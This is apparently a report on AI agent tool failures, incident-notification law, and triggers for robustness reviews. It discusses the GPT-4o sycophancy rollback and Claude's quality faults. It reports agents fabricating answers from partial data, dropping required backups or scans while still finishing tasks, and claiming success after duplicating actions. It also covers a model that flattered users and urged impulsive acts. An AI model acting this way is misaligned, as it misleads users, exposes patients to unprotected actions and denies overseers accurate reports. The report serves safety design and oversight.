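Agents have more trouble noticing faults that come without an error message. In Kraishan's tests of six models, agents treated the result as a problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of cases where the call had succeeded. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

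When a tool returns incomplete data, an agent can give a confident wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test in which a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across four models, agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 38% of runs with partial data, compared with 15% of runs where the tool denied permission. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall rate, 5.5%, but its rate with partial data was 27%. None of the four was a top model of late 2026, so the current rate may be lower.

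### When the protective step fails

Some tool calls exist only to make a later action safe, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a file before sending it. If such a call fails, the agent can often finish the task without it.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries with explicit protection requirements. When faults affected the protective step, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. With random faults, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, partly because those faults hit the protective step less often. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still completed the requested task, so a dashboard that counted completed tasks would have recorded them as successes.

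Even with no injected faults, agents acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs, so a clinic that tested only how its agent responds to failures would miss many unprotected actions.

Clearer error reports did not reliably prevent this. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped the protection after a fault in 43 of 143 runs when the tool clearly reported failure, and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown result. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even though a trustworthy check had shown them that the protection was missing. None of the models was among the strongest of 2026, and results varied widely between them. DeepSeek Flash, for example, kept the protection in all 36 runs of the first experiment in which faults affected the protective step.

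### Blocking the action until the requirement is met

If a designer writes a safety requirement as a sequence of steps, such as "scan the file, then upload it", an agent that replans after the scan fails may drop the requirement along with the old steps. It is safer to attach the requirement to the action. For example, the rule can be that no file leaves the system without a valid scan of its current contents, whichever tools the agent uses and in whatever order.

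Ma and colleagues built a control program, ARGUS, that works this way. It has a fixed list of requirements that the agent cannot change, and it takes the following steps:

1. It records evidence that each requirement has been met and ties that evidence to a particular file, destination or permission. If the file changes after a scan, the scan no longer counts.
2. It can try out the agent's new plan on a copy of the data. A copy made with a different tool can count as a backup, but only if the agent makes it before changing the original.
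3. Immediately before each sensitive action, it checks the evidence again and blocks the action if anything is missing.

The last check matters because a permission can lapse after the agent has made its plan. In 112 scripted tests with outdated permissions, a version with a live permission check blocked every action, while a version without it let them all through.

The researchers then compared unprotected agents with two versions of the control program. The 288 runs without the program had 97 losses of protection, and the 576 runs with it had none. A working gate should produce this result, so the result is mainly evidence that the program had no obvious gap in these tasks. The gate covers only actions that pass through it, and somebody must have listed the right requirements. If a clinic forgot to require an identity check before its agent sends test results, the gate would not stop the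 agent from sending them without one.

Blocking unsafe actions left some tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks if the program just blocked unsafe actions, but 21 of 33 if the program also explained what was missing and how to get it by a permitted route. With the explanation, DeepSeek Flash's completions rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Both versions had the same tools, so the improvement came from the explanation.

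Comparing these figures with an unprotected agent's completion rate would overstate the gate's downside, because most of the work a gate would have delayed should not have gone ahead without the protection. Without the gate, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of them with the protection in place.

Blocking an action can be dangerous when the action protects someone. If the clinic's agent must confirm a patient's identity before it alerts a nurse, a broken identity check could leave an urgent patient waiting. Designers therefore need to ask, for each action, whether doing nothing is safe. For urgent alerts, the clinic could drop the identity requirement or send the blocked alert to a person at once.

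### Making recovery easier

A tool's error message should indicate whether the fault is likely to last and which available call might fix it. Xu and Wu found that agents recovered from a rate limit, a temporary cap on requests, in only 6% of runs when the message read "Wait before retrying." They recovered in 88% when the message specified a wait of a few seconds and the call to repeat. General advice can lower completion rates. Gupta gave GPT-4o mini a list of unfinished steps and told it to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. Its completion rate was 8 percentage points lower than with a neutral reminder, because it gave up on rate limits that lasted only one to five seconds.

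Kaynar and colleagues gave a second model, which monitored the agent, separate rules for each type of fault. Applied to the clinic, they would look like this:

| Result of the tool call | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or temporary overload | The calendar server is busy | Retry once or twice, then use another source or report the problem |
| Permission denied | The agent's password has expired | Do not retry; use another permitted source or report the problem |
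| Not found | The patient number has a wrong digit | Look up the correct number, without guessing |
| Partial or garbled data | Only half of the day's appointments arrive | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |

This monitor, together with code that compared the agent's answers with its tools' outputs, raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut the share of wrong or unsupported ones from 17% to 11%. When tools returned partial data, the share of wrong or unsupported answers fell only from 38% to 32%, because there was usually no error to trigger the monitor. A tool can show that data is missing by stating how much it should have returned, for example "20 of 40 appointments".

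The software around the agent should enforce the retry limit, since agents often misjudge how long a fault will last. If each retry of a transient fault has an independent 50% chance of success, three retries would fix 87.5% of them. Ten would fix 99.9%, but all ten would be wasted on a permanent fault.

Even one retry can do damage if the first request worked. For example, an agent booking a clinic appointment does not know after a timeout whether the booking was made. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs when they could look up whether it had gone through, but in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress and the lookup found nothing. The agents had followed a sensible procedure, so a more careful model would not fully solve this problem.

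An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses on every retry, so that the receiving service carries out the request only once. When every tool that made changes accepted these keys, the duplicate rate in Li's tests fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried.

Designers should also limit the harm a mistaken retry can do. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The clinic can delete a duplicate calendar entry, and it can refund a second charge, although the patient will have been without the money for a while. It can't unsend a text message, so the agent should make and confirm the booking before sending one.

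Finally, the clinic should get a report of what the agent did not do. The clinic's software should compile it from the record of tool calls rather than rely on the agent's own account, because Li found that agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. The report should list each action as done, not done or unknown. For one patient, it might read, "The appointment was booked. The text message was not sent. The pharmacy has not replied, so the prescription request may not have arrived." A receptionist can then phone the patient and the pharmacy.

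## When must users and affected people be told?

Laws on AI incidents direct information to companies and authorities, and seldom to the person who received the wrong output. For example, if a clinic's software reports that a prescription request may not have arrived, most people would expect a receptionist to phone the patient, but these laws mostly don't require it.

An organisation might give four different notices:

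- A statement of known limits comes before use. The clinic might tell patients that the assistant misses about one urgent case in a hundred.
- A warning appears during use, for example a banner on the chat page when the language model is down and nurses are reading the messages.
- News of a failure comes afterwards, as when nurses phone the patients whom the assistant sorted wrongly last week.
- An incident report goes to an authority and may never become public.

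The expert group's question about informing end-users and subjects of the risks they face covers limits and warnings, but not news of a failure. The law, too, often requires one kind of notice without requiring the others. For example, a company may have to report a patient's death to a regulator within ten days without having to write to the other patients affected by the same fault.

### What providers and deployers must tell each other

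Three articles of the AI Act govern what companies tell each other about high-risk systems. They apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to state in the instructions for use what accuracy deployers can expect, which foreseeable circumstances could reduce it, and which uses or foreseeable misuses could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups. If the clinic's assistant missed 15% of urgent patients who write in a second language, that figure would belong in the instructions. The article doesn't require the clinic to tell those patients.

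Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaches the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to inform end-users or affected persons. The Act's definition of "recall", in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only systems in the hands of deployers, so a recall can also happen without end-users or affected persons knowing.

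The duty to correct a system depends on a breach of the Act, and a system can cause harm without one. For example, an assistant that misses 1% of urgent cases, the rate its provider declared, may comply fully and still miss 20 patients a week.

Deployers must also report risks and incidents to providers and authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The clinic therefore needs nurses or a spare model ready to take over so that it can suspend the system safely.

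The wording leaves a gap when staff cause the danger by ignoring the instructions. If receptionists paste their own notes into the chat and the assistant misreads them, the duty to suspend may not apply, though the clinic should still stop the practice.

### Reports of serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

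The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a full one.

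The ten-day period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the clinic hears of a death on Monday and tells the provider on Friday, four of the ten days may already have passed.

The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that reverses a bad update should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs.

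The clinic's provider would have to work out which reporting regime applies. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which may or may not include a clinic's chat service. The assistant may also count as a medical device, since EU device law covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions. For medical devices, Article 73 limits the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the provider reports deaths and injuries under device law.

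The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025 and published a draft eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. These are reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The assistant's miss rate could therefore triple for a month without a reportable incident if every missed patient recovered without serious harm.

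artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. That is formally right, but Article 73 is in the same position as the monitoring duty in Article 72 and binds nobody until the classification rules apply.

### What the AI Act gives the individual

The Act already requires one notice for ordinary users. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with AI, as the European Commission explains. A patient who knows this might be more careful, but does not learn from it how often the assistant is wrong.

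Article 26 adds two notices for high-risk systems. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers of the systems listed in Annex III must tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Both notices cover only the use of AI, so neither requires deployers to tell people about failures. For example, a bank would have to tell an applicant that software helped to assess her, but the article would not require it to tell her if it later discovered that the software had misread thousands of income figures.

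Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in certain important decisions. The European Commission has confirmed that this right has no practical effect yet. An explanation on request is also a poor substitute for notice, since people rarely ask about an error they have no reason to suspect.

### Laws that do reach individuals

*Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to inform people without undue delay when a breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must describe the breach in plain language and include its likely consequences, the measures taken or proposed, and a contact point.

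The organisation need not notify people if encryption made the data unreadable or if later measures have removed the high risk. If individual messages would take disproportionate effort, it must instead inform people publicly in an equally effective way. If the organisation fails to notify people, the authority can order it to. An AI law could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

But a wrong answer is not a data breach. Helbing, in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, defines the term as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. If the clinic's assistant showed one patient's description of chest pain to another patient, the clinic would probably have to tell the first patient. The GDPR's breach rules would not require the clinic to tell her anything if the assistant wrongly sorted her as routine based on the same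 description.

Under the GDPR, organizations must tell authorities about any data breach that poses a risk, within 72 hours where feasible, but must tell the affected individuals only if the risk is high. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) set out a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that under the amendments, which are not yet law, organizations would report only high-risk breaches to authorities, within 96 hours.

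The EU's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 also requires a company that recalls a dangerous consumer product to directly notify every affected customer it can identify. The notice may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Lawmakers had physical goods in mind, and it is unclear how far the rules extend to an online chatbot.

In the United States, a car manufacturer must report a safety defect to the federal regulator within five working days of identifying it, and must normally write to owners within 60 days of that report. This works well for private cars but badly for robotaxis. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, it had no private owners to write to because it ran its own fleet, and the recall rules did not require it to write to passengers or pedestrians.

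EU device law requires manufacturers who take corrective action on a device to send its users a "field safety notice" without delay. Users include health professionals and lay people who operate the device. If the clinic's assistant is a medical device, patients who type into it may count as users. Patients whose scans a hospital analyses with AI would not, although they depend on the output just as much.

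Health law sometimes fills this gap. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires healthcare providers to tell patients or their representatives about certain safety incidents that harmed the patient, whatever the cause. A comparable rule for lenders or employers would need a definition of harm as clear as the medical definition of injury.

### Reports by frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models have separate duties, because a language model by itself may not be a high-risk system. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article's only deadline is "without undue delay".

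The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds specific reporting deadlines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes them and the official reporting template. Companies that follow the code make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They send follow-up reports later. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one early.

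These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission, and enforcement began a year later. The supplier of the language model behind the clinic's assistant may therefore have an enforceable duty to report incidents, while the company that built the assistant has no such duty yet under the AI Act.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Such incidents include harm from stolen model weights and loss of control over an agent (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). The state attorney general can seek civil penalties (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) gives the law's history.

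The public will get much less information. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* reports that the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing annual anonymised reports by 1 January 2027. These may help researchers and lawmakers, but they can't help someone decide whether to trust an answer they received from an AI system last week.

The table lists the main duties to give notice. Those under Articles 13, 20, 26 and 73 have no practical effect yet.

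| Rule | Trigger | Sender | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Provider | Deployer | With the system |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Suspected breach of the Act | Provider | Distributors and deployers; authorities if there is a risk | Immediate correction |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Risk or serious incident | Deployer | Provider and authorities | Without undue delay; immediately for a serious incident |
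| AI Act, Article 26(7) and (11) | Use at work, or in decisions about people | Deployer | Workers; people subject to the decisions | Before use at work; none given for decisions |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct contact with an AI system | Provider | The person using it | By the first contact |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, high-risk system | Provider | Authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
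| AI Act, Article 55, and EU code | Serious incident, model with systemic risk | Provider | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | State authorities | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data breach that poses a risk | Organisation responsible for the data | Authority | 72 hours where feasible |
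| GDPR, Article 34 | Data breach that poses a high risk | Organisation responsible for the data | **Affected people** | Without undue delay |
| EU consumer recall | Recall of a dangerous product | Manufacturer or seller | **Customers it can identify** | Without undue delay |
| US vehicle recall | Safety defect | Manufacturer | Regulator, then **owners** | 5 working days; then normally 60 days |
| EU device notice | Corrective action on a device | Manufacturer | **Users of the device** | Without delay |

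The recipients in bold are, or include, private individuals who are told that something has gone wrong. These four rules all come from outside AI law.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

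Before release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, and gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days.

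OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. On 29 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI published a statement on its website late that night. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the user reports that preceded it as widespread. OpenAI published its detailed account on 2 May.

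People who follow technology news heard about the problem quickly, but OpenAI did not mention any message to individual users in its account. If someone had asked ChatGPT whether to stop taking a medicine and received enthusiastic encouragement, restoring the old model would have left that advice in their chat history. OpenAI could have used a short notice inside ChatGPT to ask people to reconsider personal advice from those five days.

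No AI incident law required any notice. SB 53 was still a bill, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were three months away. Data breach laws did not cover flattery. The same event might not be reportable today either. A company would have to connect the update with a death or another serious harm, which is difficult when the harm follows from a decision somebody made at home. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise to tell people about bad answers they had already received.

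### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find its problem. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a drop in the quality of Claude's answers to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker responses more often than it should have.

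Users began to complain in early August 2025. Their complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). An intermittent fault is easy to mistake for such variation. If a fault spoils one answer in 100, a person who asks 20 questions has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and those who do see it can't tell it from an ordinary bad answer.

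Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quotes the dates Anthropic gave on its status page for two faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse in the final week. The other affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had earlier reported a 56.5-hour problem with two Opus models.

Users could read about the Sonnet fault on the status page by 9 September, five weeks after it began and several days after it ended. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had found the root causes and put mitigations in place. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September. The later reports were candid and technically detailed, but a status page informs only people who check it, and the phrase "a small percentage of requests" doesn't help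 a programmer decide which of last month's code to recheck.

As far as the public record shows, the law required none of this. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect three days before the Sonnet fault began, but Sonnet 4 had been out since May, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Even if the rules had applied, worse answers would have counted as a serious incident only if they led to serious harm. California's SB 53 was not yet law, since the governor signed it twelve days after Anthropic published its explanation.

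Both companies learned a good deal from their users, and both explained themselves publicly although the law did not require it. The timing probably differed largely because the faults did. OpenAI had changed one model for everybody on a known date, while Anthropic had three overlapping faults that each affected some requests. Intermittent faults therefore make it harder for a provider to notify users quickly, even though that is when users most need a notice.

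### Do warnings change what people do?

Early notice is useful only if it is usually right and people act on it. If a clinic labelled just 100 urgent cases a week and alerted all its patients whenever the weekly miss rate passed 2%, it would send about four needless alerts a year even if the assistant was performing normally. Patients might reasonably stop reading the alerts after the second or third.

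Studies of other warnings support this concern. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides were probably sensible, because the software warned about drug combinations that were harmless for the patient in question. But doctors who repeatedly dismiss irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one out of habit.

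Warnings can also work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser security warnings and found that users don't click through all of them. Firefox users ignored fewer than one in ten warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, while Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. The warnings differed in design, in the danger they described and in how often they were false, so the study can't isolate the cause of the gap.

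Neither study tested notices about AI failures, and a prescription alert interrupts a decision, whereas a failure notice arrives after the decision has been made. Still, the studies give a reason to doubt that a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes" protects people much. The line stays the same whether or not the system is failing. A notice such as "If you wrote to us about chest pain since Monday, phone this number" appears less often and tells the reader what to do.

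Disclosure can also help people who want to misuse a system. If the clinic announced that a certain phrase always made the assistant mark a case as urgent, some patients would use it to jump the queue. A company that published the details of an unrepaired security hole would take a greater risk. This is a good reason to withhold technical details until the fault is repaired, and to give them to the provider and the authorities first. But secrecy would not have protected anyone from the flattering GPT-4o or the faults in Claude, and the risk of misuse seldom justifies saying nothing to the people at risk, who need to know what to do but not how to reproduce the fault.

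### A decision rule for the clinic

The evidence needed for a notice should depend on the cost of being wrong. A banner for a few hours costs little, while thousands of phone calls take nurses away from other patients. The clinic could adopt this rule before launch:

1. Before every conversation, tell patients that an AI system will sort their message, that it misses about 1% of urgent cases, and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance instead.
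2. If the seven-day miss rate passes 2% or the fallback takes over, show a warning in the chat with the expected waiting time, and send doubtful cases to nurses.
3. If clinicians confirm that the assistant has been missing more patients than the clinic tolerates, contact those who may still be in danger. Do this before anyone has found the cause.
4. If a clinician finds that the assistant missed a particular patient, tell that patient personally, even if the monitor never raised an alarm. If there was serious harm, inform the provider the same day so that the legal reports can start.

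The third step requires choosing whom to contact. Suppose a bad update raises the miss rate to 5% for a week. The assistant has then missed 100 urgent patients, whose conversations are among the 93,200 it sorted as routine. A search for worrying words finds 3,000 conversations, including 60 of the missed cases. The clinic could have nurses phone those 3,000 patients and text the others a list of danger signs and a number to call. In the table, each call takes three minutes, and half of the missed patients who get the text respond to it, as do 5% of the other recipients.

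| Action | Nurse time | Missed patients found | Nurse time per missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone everyone | 4,660 hours | 100 | 47 hours |
| Phone the 3,000 with worrying words | 150 hours | 60 | 2.5 hours |
| Text the other 90,200 | 226 hours | 20 | 11 hours |

Phoning some patients and texting the rest would find 80 of the 100 in about 8% of the time needed to phone everyone. The text works because patients who feel worse are more likely to respond. It would miss people who can't read it or who think their symptoms are normal, so the clinic should send it in several languages and describe the symptoms in plain words. The clinic should phone the 3,000 first, since some of those patients may have only hours.

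The clinic also depends on its suppliers to report faults. If a fault in the language model tripled the assistant's miss rate and the supplier took five weeks to announce it, as with Sonnet 4, the assistant would miss 200 more urgent patients than usual before the announcement. With complete labels, the clinic's own seven-day rate would pass its limit after about four days, plus labelling time, so the clinic might well know before the supplier does. It should send its evidence to its suppliers at once. Its contract should also require the provider to report any suspected fault within a day, and the provider should get the same promise from the language-model company.

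## Which changes and events should trigger a new robustness review?

When a supplier reports a fault or announces a new model, the clinic must decide whether the results of its acceptance trial still apply. A robustness review reassesses whether the system behaves reliably and safely. It can take weeks, so the clinic can't repeat it after every small update. Before launch, the clinic therefore needs to list the changes and events that require a review.

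### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at the clinic | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | The supplier replaces the language model | A new virus that makes old answers wrong |
| A change in use or surroundings | The clinic opens the chat to patients in a second town | A faulty update, if the patients stay the same |
| Evidence of harm or an alarm | The seven-day miss rate passes 2% | A danger that has not hurt anyone yet |
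| The passing of time | A year has gone by since the last review | A problem that starts the week after a review |

The expert group asked only about changes to the system. That trigger is harder to apply than it looks, because changing one system can also change the surroundings of another. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them on the ward afterwards and uses looser alarm thresholds for patients with low scores.

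Suppose the first vendor recalibrates its risk scores on newer data. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but they no longer resemble the scores used to validate the ward monitor, which may get worse at detecting patients in trouble. Because the first vendor made a planned, routine update and the second changed nothing, only the hospital is in a position to notice that the combination needs a review.

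Evidence of harm should include reports from people as well as software alarms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The paper also notes that no system for recording near misses with AI is widely used, although other high-risk industries routinely record theirs.

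### California's freeway restriction

Near misses led to a prominent restriction on Waymo's driverless taxis in 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its taxis had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

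On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

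Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. The recurrence was evidence that the summer review had been too weak.

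Waymo's cars will stay barred from freeways until the company shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then decide whether freeway driving can resume. Press reports of this condition mention no maximum error rate, number of test miles or deadline.

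A numerical threshold would help, because the summer's fix also seemed to work for about four months. By the rule of three, showing that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures requires about 3,000 encounters without an incursion. The closures also need to vary, because a fix can work on every layout of cones and signs that prompted it and still fail on a new one. Waymo says it is continuing to drive on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and those drives can provide some of this evidence if it counts each time a specialist has to intervene.

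### Substantial modification in EU law

The AI Act attaches a legal consequence to substantial modifications of an AI system. Article 3(23) defines these as changes after supply that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

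The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after such a change, even if only its current deployer continues to use it. Like the other requirements for high-risk systems, this one has no practical effect before December 2027.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act treats any change that "may affect" compliance as substantial, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This is broader than the definition in Article 3. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment.

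CERRE applies these rules to the example of software that ranks applicants for shop jobs. A retailer starts using the software to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, and because the retailer made them, it would become the provider of the modified system, with all the provider's duties.

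Other changes to the same software are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could change its accuracy for some groups. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, which changes who gets an interview without altering any code. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Whether any of these changes is substantial depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

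A new assessment can build on the previous one. CERRE cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not change.

The weak point is that, under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, with no outside body involved. A lender's software supplier could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost any later update falls within them, and nobody outside the company would have to approve the description first.

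The exemption for systems already on the market depends on a different test. According to recital 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged". According to a later sentence in the recital, a "significant change" ends it. Neither the recital nor the amended article explains whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change of design, which is the question most software suppliers will have.

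### Plans for change in the United States

The manufacturer of a medical device must normally make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the manufacturer to instead include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in its application. Once the FDA has reviewed and authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make any change that follows it without another submission.

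The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications specifies the planned changes and how the device should perform after them.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
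- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The plan can cover both updates that people install and models that update themselves. It shouldn't include minor changes that never needed a submission, which the manufacturer only has to document. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three elements but isn't binding.

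If the FDA regulated the clinic's assistant as a device, the provider could plan to retrain it every three months and release a new version only if it passed a specified test. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so the provider would need labelled conversations from other clinics. Adding a feature that sorts photographs of rashes would fall outside such a plan and would probably need a new submission.

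This scheme is hard to apply to a new language model from the supplier, because the provider can't describe the characteristics of a model that doesn't exist yet. The provider can describe the tests that any replacement must pass, but a regulator would have to accept that those tests cover whatever is different about the new model.

### Who pays when an update causes harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

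A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

The directive doesn't require a review, but it gives providers a financial reason to keep evidence of one. It also counters the incentive to leave older high-risk systems unchanged so that they stay exempt from the AI Act. A provider that freezes an ageing triage assistant for this reason could still have to compensate a patient injured because the provider withheld a necessary safety update.

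The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. An applicant who lost only money because a faulty update led the system to reject her loan would need another legal basis for her claim. Claimants must also prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some circumstances.

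### Triggers for the most capable models

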